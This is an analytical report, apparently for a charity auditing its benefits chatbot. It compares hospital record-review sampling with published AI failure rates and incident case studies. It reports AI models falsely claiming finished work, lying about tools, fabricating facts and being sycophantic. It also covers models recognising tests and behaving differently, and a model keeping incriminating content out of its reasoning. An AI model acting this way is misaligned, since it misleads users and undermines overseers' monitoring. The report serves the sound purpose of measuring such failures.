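A Norwegian hospital group reviewed 70 records every two weeks and found a higher rate of harm than similar groups that reviewed ten. Mevik, Griffin and colleagues (2016), in *Does increasing the size of bi-weekly samples of records influence results*, tested whether the sample size explained the difference. They drew samples of both sizes from the group's 14,267 discharges in 2010.

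| | 10 records a fortnight | 70 records a fortnight |
|---|---|---|
| Records read in the year | 240 | 1,680 |
| Harmful events found | 45 | 447 |
| Events per 1,000 patient days (95% interval) | 27.2 (20.3–36.4) | 39.3 (35.8–43.1) |
| Patients harmed | 12.5% | 21% |

The rate was 45% higher in the large sample, and Mevik and colleagues suggest that the small samples underestimated it. Sampling theory does not support that explanation. A small random sample gives a less precise rate, but the rate is about as likely to be too high as too low, with some skew when events are rare. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in fifty.

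The two samples also differed in how records were chosen and read, but the cause of the gap can't be determined from the study. For the large sample, staff took either five or ten records from each of nine hospital services, so smaller services carried more weight than they would in a simple random sample. Adjusting for the resulting differences widened the gap. Two nurses read every record in the small sample, while a single nurse or physician read each record in the large one. A second reader should raise the count, so this doesn't explain the gap either, unless the physicians noticed things the nurses didn't.

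It gives clearer evidence about how unstable small samples are. Ten records a fortnight yielded fewer than two events on average, so the rate on the hospital's control chart swung widely. The small sample also triggered an alarm for an unusual change that the large sample, from the same hospital and year, did not confirm. A manager who saw only the small sample might have spent weeks looking for a cause.

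Infections were the most common harm in both samples, and the mix of harms looked similar, although 45 events are too few to rule out substantial differences. The small sample contained no injuries from childbirth and no deaths caused by care. Mevik and colleagues recommend finding such deaths by other methods, such as investigating every death in the hospital. They also suggest reading 8–10% of all discharges, but precision depends on the number of records read and hardly at all on their share of discharges.

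### Whether review teams agree

Mevik and colleagues had their two teams read the same 50 records to check that both applied the same standard. The teams agreed well on whether harm had occurred, with a kappa of 0.75. In *Is inter-rater reliability of Global Trigger Tool results altered*, three teams read 120 records from a hospital group in northern Norway, and agreement was also substantial, even though some of the reviewers changed.

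Teams from different hospitals agree less well. In *Assessment of adverse events in medical care*, Schildmeijer, Nilsson and Årestedt (2012) had five experienced teams, each from a different Swedish hospital, review the same 50 admissions. The teams agreed poorly on which patients had suffered harm and how severe it was. Each hospital may have its own rules for borderline cases, such as how much vomiting counts as an injury. Griffin and Resar tell each team to agree on such rules locally and advise against using the tool to compare hospitals.

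Training improves reviewers' agreement, though not always enough. In one test described in the New Zealand review, kappas ranged from −0.08 to 0.51 before training and from 0.16 to 0.70 after it. According to the review, moderate agreement may prevent a hospital from detecting real changes over time. *An evaluation of the Global trigger Tool method* (2025) noted that researchers still had not reached consensus on whether teams can reproduce their own earlier findings.

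This gives the charity a reason to keep the same reviewer as long as possible and to write down each decision about a borderline case. Another charity that reports half as many failures may just have a more lenient reviewer.

### Why one hospital rarely sees a trend

Griffin and Resar advise hospitals to collect at least 12 fortnightly results, and preferably 24, before treating them as a baseline. That takes six months to a year, and even then a hospital can detect only large changes.

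The Swedish hospital found no significant change in its harm rate between 2009 and 2012, despite new infection controls, rapid response teams and regular checks on hand hygiene. Rutberg and colleagues conclude that improvements were reaching the wards slowly. They may be right, but a sample this small could easily have missed a moderate improvement. With 240 records a year and a fifth of patients harmed, the rate would have to fall by nearly half, to about 11%, for a comparison of two years to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

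Pooling records from many hospitals reveals much smaller changes. Norway required all its hospitals to use the tool, and *Monitoring adverse events in Norwegian hospitals from 2010 to 2013* (Deilkås, Bukholm and colleagues, 2015) combined 40,851 records. The share of patients harmed fell from 16.1% in 2011 to 13.0% in 2013, a fall of 3.1 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 5.2). Each team contributed 240 records a year. If a single team's hospital had improved by the national amount, that team's records would have shown a significant fall only about 16% of the time.

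Even the national figure may partly reflect a change in the reviewers' standards. The fall was mainly in the mildest category, such as a bruise that needed a plaster, and the drop in more serious harm could have been due to chance. Danish colleagues told the researchers that, in their experience, teams' standards for mild harm can shift over time. Clinicians found the results frustrating because they could learn little about their own ward from a hospital-wide rate.

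Missouri Baptist Medical Center in St. Louis did record a large improvement. It reviewed 20 records a month, and its rate of harmful events fell from 35 per 100 admissions in 2004 to 9.5 in 2006. In a year's sample, that is a drop from roughly 84 events to 23, which is far too large to be chance. The same clinicians read the records throughout, so a change of staff can't explain the drop, but a gradual change in their standards might. In 2008 the rate rose again, from 20.5 to 31 events per 1,000 patient days, and the hospital attributed the rise to harm that occurred before patients were admitted. If stays were as long as in 2006, the rise amounts to about 32 events instead of 21. Chance would produce a difference that large about one time in six, so the rise may not have had a specific cause.

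### Second readings in radiology

Radiologists check one another's work by rereading scans. In RADPEER, a programme of the American College of Radiology, a radiologist who opens an old scan to compare it with a new one also scores a colleague's original report on the old scan. This takes little extra time because the radiologist has to look at the old scan anyway.

The scores depend on radiologists' willingness to mark a colleague down. According to *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, critics of RADPEER and similar schemes say that participants record fewer disagreements than expected, particularly serious ones. In blinded studies, radiologists may disagree on 30% of scans or more. Some critics blame the gap on a reluctance to criticise colleagues. But part of it arises because research studies include more abnormal scans. Most disagreements concern something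 the first reader missed, which is less likely to happen on a normal scan.

Hospitals where consultants check trainees' reports record rates between these extremes. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants disagreed with 14.5% of trainees' reports on 993 CT and MRI scans from 21 night shifts. The disagreement could have changed the patient's treatment in 5.6% of cases and was major in 1.8%. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* found a similar overall rate, 14% of 1,250 CT scans, but classed 6% as major. Trainees probably make more mistakes than qualified radiologists, so these figures do not measure how much RADPEER misses. The consultants were also correcting juniors as part of their job, which is socially easier than scoring an equal.

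Some radiology departments have replaced scoring with peer learning, in which radiologists submit instructive cases, including their own mistakes, for colleagues to discuss. People have less reason to hide an error if it won't count against anyone. *Telemedicine-based system for quality management and peer review in radiology* similarly recommends that errors found by second reading in a network of municipal outpatient hospitals be used for education and case conferences instead of punishment. However, cases chosen because they are instructive cannot be used to calculate an error rate, and the same is true of loans that bank examiners choose by judgement.

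The charity's reviewer could face similar pressure if a close colleague wrote the chatbot's instructions, or if trustees treat every failure as someone's fault. The charity can use the random sample to count failures and also discuss one or two instructive conversations at a staff meeting. It should keep those discussions separate from any judgement of staff performance.

### How far the comparison with chatbot logs holds

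The charity can reasonably expect its audit to find common problems that nobody has reported. Its users may report even less than hospital staff do, because someone who gets a plausible but wrong answer about benefits has no reason to complain until a claim fails, and may not complain even then.

The hospitals had an advantage because patient harm was common. At the Swedish hospital's rate, ten random records have a 90% chance of including at least one harmed patient. If a failure affects 1% of conversations, ten conversations have only a 10% chance of including it. The charity's 50 conversations have at least a 90% chance of including a failure only if it affects 4.5% of conversations or more. Incomplete or inaccurate answers may well be that common, but failed hand-overs are much rarer.

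The hospital rate also combines dozens of kinds of harm. Classen and colleagues found only three injuries from falls in their 795 records, so a hospital reading 20 records a month would find one about every 13 months. If the charity also combines all consequential mistakes, its total will be large enough to be useful, but a steady total could hide a serious new failure.

Medical records also show what happened to the patient, so a nurse reviewing them can often work backwards from the injury. Ward nurses note the bleeding, the laboratory measures it, and a readmission appears weeks later. In 40 of the 197 harmed patients at the Swedish hospital, the harm came to light only after discharge. A chat log usually stops when the user closes the window. If the chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she cannot claim, the log contains the answer but not the months she then spends without the money, so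 the charity's reviewer has to recognise the mistake from the answer itself. Where users have agreed to it, the charity could recover some of this information by checking whether people in the sample later contacted an adviser.

Copying the tool's definition of harm would also be a mistake, because the definition excludes injuries caused by missing treatment. Many of a chatbot's most important failures are omissions, such as leaving out the savings limit or failing to hand over a user in crisis.

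Finally, hospital staff and routines change little from month to month, so a year of small samples can describe a fairly stable service. At the charity, twelve monthly audits might span two or three versions of the model. But the charity can change every later conversation by correcting one instruction, while the Swedish hospital had to change staff habits on every ward. A bad edit can also cause a sudden, large rise in failures, which a monthly sample of 50 is far more likely to reveal than a gradual improvement like Norway's.

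## How common failures are in live AI traffic

Earlier sections assumed failure rates of 10%, 2% or 0.1% because a charity that has just begun its audits does not know its own rate. Large AI developers have enough traffic to measure theirs, and they have published some results since 2025. These figures describe general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, so they may not apply to a benefits chatbot, but they show which failures a sample of 50 conversations could plausibly contain.

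### Twenty kinds of failure in ChatGPT

OpenAI published the most detailed measurements in June 2026, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model wrote the next reply, and language models graded it for each kind of failure. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on live replies and compared the results with the forecasts.

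The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. The graders tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven involve content OpenAI forbids, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others concern honesty, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing it. The table gives some of the live rates for GPT-5.4 and applies them to the charity's chatbot. At an assumed five replies per conversation, the chatbot sends 10,000 replies a month and the reviewer reads 250 of them.

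| Kind of failure | Per 100,000 replies | Expected in a month | Chance that the audit contains one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322 | 32 | 55% |
| False claims of finished work | 259 | 26 | 48% |
| Lying about tools | 207 | 21 | 40% |
| Sexual content | 110 | 11 | 24% |
| Harassment | 63 | 6 | 15% |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 3.7 | 0.4 | 1% |

At these rates, the monthly sample would take 1.3 months on average to include a fabrication, and nine years to include an unsafe reply about self-harm. In either case, the deployment would produce about forty replies of that kind before one appeared in the sample.

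If no reply fell into more than one category of failure, all the failures in the study would affect 1.4% of GPT-5.4's replies. The charity would have 144 failed replies a month, and its sample would include at least one of them 97% of the time. Nearly three-quarters of them would involve fabricated facts, false claims of finished work, hidden uncertainty or false reports of what a tool returned. The reviewer could therefore find a failure almost every month without learning anything about failures involving self-harm.

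### What the percentages assume

The 55% chance of finding a fabrication is calculated as if the 250 replies were independent. If either every reply in a conversation failed or none did, the sample would amount to only 50 independent observations, and the chance would be 15%. With two or three replies per conversation instead of five, the chance would be about a third, even if the replies were independent.

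The calculation also covers only whether the sample contains a fabrication, and the reviewer still has to recognise it. That may be hard, because Williams and colleagues' grader counted a reply only if the model's reasoning, the text it generates before answering, indicated that the information was untrue. Suppose the charity's chatbot writes in its reasoning that the search found no savings limit, then gives the user one anyway. A grader with access to the reasoning can see the contradiction, but the charity's log holds only the reply, so the reviewer would have to check the figure against the guidance.

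The same definition leaves out ordinary mistakes. If an outdated page leads the model to the wrong savings limit, its reasoning will show no sign of the error. This may be one reason the 0.3% fabrication rate is so far below the 10% of GOV.UK Chat answers that the Government Digital Service found inaccurate. The charity should expect many more wrong answers than fabricated ones.

The rates also depend on the graders, which OpenAI had validated but still make mistakes. When failures are very rare, false alarms can outnumber them. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would produce ten false alarms per 100,000 replies, more than twice the reported number of unsafe self-harm replies. OpenAI accepts some false alarms in its own monitoring of mental-health conversations because a stricter detector would miss too many real cases.

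Some grading errors follow a pattern. OpenAI traced a low score for GPT-5.5 on hateful content to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. A grader could make the same mistake with a benefits chatbot if a user pasted in an abusive letter from a landlord and asked what it meant.

### Rates that change between models and within them

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the live rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

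Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to technical differences between the simulation and the live service, rather than to changes in what users asked. The charity could make a similar mistake if it tested a copy of its chatbot that had a slightly different search step, which is a good reason to send seeded tests through the live service.

The researchers finalised their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the live results. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed a lot. For example, lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 replies, and the simulation had predicted 198. The charity's audit could not have revealed even that change, because the average number of cases in its sample would have risen only from 0.16 to 0.52.

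Failure rates also varied while the model stayed the same. For the median category, Williams and colleagues found more variation within one model's time in service than between successive models, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI was also updating the models' instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation. So the charity can't assume its failure rate was constant all year just because the supplier's model name didn't change.

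### Why test results do not give live rates

Before each release, OpenAI also tests its models on difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the harassment prompts, more than 300 times its rate of 0.063% in live traffic.

Good test results can also be misleading. All four models in the study passed every test prompt about extremism, but the live rate of extremist content rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. For help with violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on the difficult prompts, yet its live rate was almost half as high. Among the 13 cases where a failure's live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7, close to chance, while the simulation predicted it in 12.

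Models can also distinguish tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify each transcript in a large set as a test or real use. It classified 99–100% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the live ones and 5.1% of the simulated conversations, which began with real users' messages. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file with a particular name.

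A model that can classify a transcript when asked may not notice a test while taking one, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. Such statements appeared in 27% of transcripts from tests for scheming (covert pursuit of the model's own aims), but in only 0.018% of live conversations. OpenAI reports in a separate post that this kind of awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

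It is hard to know whether newer models recognise tests less often. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, saw the model mention being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. But the count covers only what the model puts into words, and Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* repeats a warning in OpenAI's own safety report that fewer mentions may not be good news.

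For the charity, the risk depends on how the hand-over rule works. Ordinary software that looks for fixed phrases will treat "I want to kill myself" the same way in a test as in a real conversation. But a language model that decides when to hand over might recognise a lone message about suicide, with no question about benefits, as a test and respond more carefully than usual. Staff can make the test more realistic by placing the message partway through a past conversation with the identifying details removed.

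### What 700,000 conversations can rule out

Williams and colleagues also ran an automated search of about 700,000 live GPT-5.4 conversations for kinds of misbehaviour that were not on their list. They found none, but they could rule out only new kinds that affected more than about 0.003% of replies.

The researchers based that threshold on the assumptions that the search would always detect a new kind of misbehaviour if the sample contained at least ten examples of it, and that there could be up to ten unknown kinds. To keep the total risk of missing one below 5%, each kind could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. This requires a kind to appear 20 times on average, and 20 in 700,000 is about 0.003%. If there were only one unknown kind and the search could detect it from one example, the rule of three would put the limit at about 0.0004%.

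Little evidence supports the first assumption. The researchers found that their method would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, but that was a single behaviour and a relatively common one.

A human reader may also need more than one example to recognise a new problem. If the charity's reviewer dismisses the first odd reply as a fluke and takes the problem seriously only after seeing a second, the upper bound on the rate of an unnoticed kind of failure rises from 5.8% of conversations to 9.1%. A new fault could then affect 180 conversations a month without the reviewer noticing a pattern.

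### Rates per user, per conversation and per reply

Other developers' measurements, and some of OpenAI's, use different units. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis or unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. These estimates measure how often users send messages that could trigger a failure, not how often the model fails.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
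|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The share of users is higher because one person may send many messages in a week, only a few of which show any distress. The definitions for suicide also differ, since the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit ones. The weekly user rate describes a person's whole week of use, so the charity should not apply it to its 2,000 conversations.

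A failure can also be rare across all replies but common among replies to the inputs that trigger it. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, but by OpenAI's earlier estimate only about 50 of every 100,000 messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that about 7% of those messages received an unsafe reply. This is only a rough illustration, because the figures come from different models and months and the categories do not match exactly. Still, the charity's trustees would worry far more about a 7% failure rate among people in crisis than about a 0.0037% rate across all replies.

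A percentage reduction in a failure doesn't show how common the failure was to begin with. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, which could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, used automated graders to check 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for any that could distort a user's beliefs, or lead the user to judge or act against their own values (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). In 0.076% of conversations there was a severe risk of distorted beliefs, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion or invented information. At that rate the charity would have one or two such conversations a month, and a sample of 50 would have a 4% chance of including one. The Decoder reports that milder forms of the three risks occurred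 in one conversation in 50 to 70, so the sample would probably include at least one of those.

Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. They consider this a lower bound, since people who act on bad advice may never return to the chat to mention it. Their graders may also have missed some cases. The first, cheaper grader discarded a little over 10% of the conversations that it should have passed on. The second used a four-step scale and was within one step of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but a severe case rated as moderate would also count as within one step.

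The study also found that users were more likely than usual to give a thumbs-up to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. If the charity's reviewer read only poorly rated conversations, they would tend to miss this kind of failure, but a random sample does not have that bias.

### Adjusting the rates for a benefits chatbot

A large provider's average risk rate can be much too low for a specialised service, because the average includes so many routine requests. About 40% of the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied were about software development, where fewer than 1% carried a moderate or severe risk. The share was about 5% for health and 8% for relationships. A sample of 50 conversations about relationships would include at least one risky conversation more than 98% of the time, compared with less than 40% for software.

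Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) shows the same effect for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. Automated graders found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance on what to do, and in 25% of the subset about relationships. But only about 6% of all conversations were requests for personal guidance, so the sycophantic ones made up about 0.5% of Claude's total traffic. A service that mainly gave personal guidance would greatly underestimate its rate of sycophancy if it relied on the lower figure.

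Sycophancy was also more common when users pushed back, at 18% compared with 9%. The charity's users may push back often. Someone who has just learned that they do not qualify might insist that a neighbour in the same position receives the payment, and the chatbot might then abandon a correct answer. The consequences could also be worse, because the charity's users may have nobody else to correct a mistake. Some people told Claude that they were using AI because they could not reach or afford a professional.

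OpenAI's rates don't cover chatbots like the charity's, because Williams and colleagues excluded all traffic from the API, the interface that other organisations use to build services on OpenAI's models. They also excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. The study covered only OpenAI's "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer, so a charity that rents a cheaper model without that step might see more errors.

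Other published failure rates are probably higher than the charity's. Few people ask a benefits website for sexual content, and the charity's filter should block some of what the model produces. Calculator hacking can't occur in a chatbot without a web browser. OpenAI says its safeguards work better in short conversations. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide but respond unsafely many messages later. The charity's conversations are short, so that problem should be less common there.

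In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) reran about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 with newer OpenAI models and compared the failure rates with those in live ChatGPT traffic. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates differed by a factor of about three on average, which gives some idea of how large the total error could be. The errors were much larger for failures, such as fabricated facts and lying about tools, that mostly arise when a model uses tools or carries out long tasks.

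A monthly audit would have a 24% chance of containing a fabrication if the charity's true fabrication rate were a third of GPT-5.4's, and a 91% chance if it were three times GPT-5.4's. The real uncertainty is even greater because the charity's chatbot has its own instructions, search step and users.

The models also change quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's staff. This is little evidence about benefits advice. OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so a grader that relies on the reasoning to identify fabricated facts might count fewer of them even if users were receiving just as many.

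Changes in measurement can also create false trends. In July 2026, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy in 8.6 of every 100,000 replies, about a seventh of GPT-5.4's live rate. The forecast for poor mental-health replies was about 20 per 100,000, roughly four times GPT-5.4's rate. Neither comparison is reliable, because OpenAI had changed its methods in the meantime, which also prevented it from fairly checking its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. The charity can avoid this problem by keeping a set of past conversations, as far as its privacy rules allow, and having the reviewer regrade them whenever it changes the definition of a failure.

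## Live systems that behaved differently from their tests

Calculator hacking is one of several faults that reached users of an AI service after its developer had tested it. Developers, journalists and public auditors have described some of the others, reporting what the tests had shown, what went wrong and who noticed. Their accounts often contain enough detail to estimate whether the charity would have caught the same fault by reading 50 conversations a month.

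### A routing error in Claude

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's servers began sending some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to machines configured for much longer inputs. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the error at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

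Two other bugs overlapped with this one. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other sometimes made the software discard the model's most probable next word.

Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and a trial release to a small group. They missed all three bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began complaining in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis, because they limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not reported. Detailed user reports helped the company isolate the bugs, according to *Model output quality* (2025), its public log of the incident.

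If the charity's chatbot had run on Sonnet 4, a sample of 50 conversations would have had a 33% chance of including an affected one at a rate of 0.8%. Even if the worst hour's rate had applied throughout the last three days of August, the chance for the whole month would have been only about two-thirds. If the charity had rented the model through Amazon's cloud service, where the error never affected more than 0.18% of requests, the chance would have been at most 9%. Reading several replies in each conversation would hardly have helped, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, which concentrated the bad replies in a few conversations.

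The reviewer might also have read an affected conversation without noticing anything unusual. A misrouted request produced a worse answer, not an error message, and the charity's log would not show which server had replied. Anyone would notice a Thai word in an answer about housing costs, but a muddled explanation of the savings limit would look like an ordinary mistake by the model.

The audit at the start of September would have come only a few days before the fix, but the charity could still have sent its supplier any strange conversations it found. Anthropic was short of that kind of evidence.

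### Three changes to Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, complained about it for a month. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, each of which affected different users at different times.

On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the amount of reasoning the model did by default, because long pauses made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits. Users disliked the tradeoff, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

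The second change was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug made the software keep deleting it at every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repeated itself. The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the problem harder to reproduce inside the company. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after releasing it.

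The third change, on 16 April, was a new instruction telling the model to keep its messages short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When Anthropic later ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction after four days.

Users noticed the problems before Anthropic could explain them. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users enabled it to find and fix the problems.

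A reviewer could have recognised the memory bug from a single transcript, but only by choosing a session that someone had resumed after an hour's break and reading enough of it to see Claude repeat itself. The effect of the instruction to be brief would have been too small to detect in any monthly sample. A reviewer would need about 2,900 conversations from each month to have an 80% chance of confirming a fall from 80% good replies to 77%, which is more than the charity's chatbot receives.

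The charity could easily make the same mistake. An instruction to keep answers short might lead its chatbot to leave out the conditions attached to a benefit. Staff would be more likely to notice the omission in the answers to the fixed weekly questions than in the monthly sample.

### GPT-4o and the testers who felt something was off

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

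OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it released a model update. Its standard tests generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group and compares the results with those for the old one. No test measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, thought the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between the test results and these impressions, and it released the update.

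The company finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage, internal signals and user feedback clearly showed that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

One likely reason the A/B test was misleading is that it relied partly on the same signal as the training. OpenAI had begun rewarding the model for replies that received a thumbs-up, and the A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings. These ratings can favour agreeable answers, so a model that had learned to please people would tend to score well in both training and the test.

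Willison (2025), a software developer, thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. OpenAI largely agrees and says it will now block a release over qualitative concerns even when the metrics look good. The case supports having someone read or talk to the system without a fixed checklist. But the testers' warning was vague, some were more concerned about tone and style, and the warning's importance is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. If testers had been uneasy about all of them, the company could have learned little from their unease about this one.

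If the charity's chatbot had behaved this way for the same five days, about eight of the 50 conversations in April's sample would have come from that period. A reviewer reading them in date order might have noticed the change in tone, though any one warm reply would have looked like politeness. The report would have arrived in May, after the fault had ended. But if the charity had caused the problem itself by telling its chatbot to be more encouraging, it would not have had feedback from millions of users to reveal the mistake within days, and the monthly reading might have been its first chance to notice. A space on the audit form for "anything that felt odd" would let the reviewer record an impression that did not meet any written definition of failure.

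### Tessa before and after its upgrade

Tessa, a chatbot designed to help prevent eating disorders, is both a well-documented example of successful routine log reading and one of the best-known failures of a charity's chatbot. Its first version could give only replies that people had written in advance. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how seven of the researchers divided up its transcripts every month from December 2019 to May 2020. The team reviewed up to 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and about 105,000 chatbot messages.

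The readers found serious faults in the chatbot, Tessa. When it asked users to name things they liked about themselves, one wrote that she hated her appearance and had no friends, and Tessa praised her for recognising her great qualities. Another user set herself the goal of not eating, and Tessa told her to pat herself on the back. The crisis module, which asks about suicidal thoughts, activated nine times. In one case the user had written only that she was hurting herself with negative conversations. Tessa then repeated itself until she gave up and never returned.

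The readers also found that a change the team made to the reminders in January 2020 had left some users unable to unsubscribe. The researchers kept correcting the scripts, and they found only a few minor errors in the 26,305 comments they read from 10 March onwards.

The whole team spent no more than 60 hours on this reading over six months, or about ten hours a month. Each reader covered at least 2,000 lines an hour, or less than two seconds a line. At that speed, the charity could skim its entire monthly log in about ten hours, even if every conversation had ten messages. But Tessa's readers could go quickly because the same scripted sentences kept recurring, and a benefits chatbot that writes every answer afresh needs slower reading.

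It is also unclear how much Tessa's readers missed, because they had no written criteria and nobody measured whether they agreed with each other. A sample of 50 users would probably have revealed the misplaced praise, which could follow any sad or hostile answer, but would have been much less likely to reveal the problem with the crisis module. If the module's nine activations involved nine different people, a random 50 of the 2,409 users had a 17% chance of including at least one of them.

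Chan and colleagues recommended that regular reading continue after developers consider a chatbot finished, because a later change could introduce new faults. In 2022, Cass, which ran Tessa for the American charity National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), added a feature that used generative AI to compose new answers. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that NEDA says nobody told it about this change, while Cass says the contract covered it. The researchers' tests and reading had covered only the earlier version, which could not compose answers.

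In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had once had an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people with these disorders. It soon gave her advice on losing weight. She publicised the conversation, and NEDA took the chatbot down within 24 hours of receiving her screenshots. A psychologist who also tried Tessa got some of the same advice, according to Global News.

NEDA had received earlier warnings. In October 2022, the head of another eating-disorder organisation complained that Tessa had told her to choose "healthy" snacks, and someone removed the wording. Cass says that reply was scripted, but the researcher who led Tessa's development denies that her team wrote it. Early in 2023, NEDA reported a different answer, which Cass corrected and says came from the new feature. Neither complaint led NEDA to discover that the chatbot could now write its own replies.

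The share of users who received diet advice is unknown. Gizmodo quotes NEDA as saying that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that it had not seen such comments before. If the advice appeared in 1% of conversations, five monthly samples of 50 conversations would have had a 92% chance of including it at least once. But the reviewer would have needed the right expertise to recognize the problem. Maxwell pointed out that the advice might sound harmless to most people, and a reviewer who checked only for rudeness or factual errors could have passed it. Anyone who knew about the upgrade could have found the problem sooner by asking Tessa a few questions, as Maxwell did.

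### New York's chatbot for business owners

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Future updates and expansion of MyCity's chatbot capabilities* (2024), Matthew Fraser, the city's technology chief, later told the city council that staff had tested it extensively and that members of the public had also tried it. The public trial measured how people felt about the tool, but business owners could enjoy using it without knowing whether its legal information was right.

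In March 2024, journalists found that New York City's chatbot for small businesses often gave wrong answers. When they asked questions that a business owner might ask, it replied that employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. Earlier that month, the city's commissioner for small businesses had said the chatbot had earned people's trust (The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024)). At a hearing that October, another official could not say what testing had preceded the launch or how much errors had since fallen (citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024)).

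Fraser said that after the news reports, staff looked up every time someone had asked the chatbot one of the reported questions and found very few cases beyond those published (citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024)). He may have meant that few people had asked, or that few had received a wrong answer. If few had asked, a random sample would rarely have included those questions. The journalists were in effect running seeded tests, so they did not have to wait for a user to ask.

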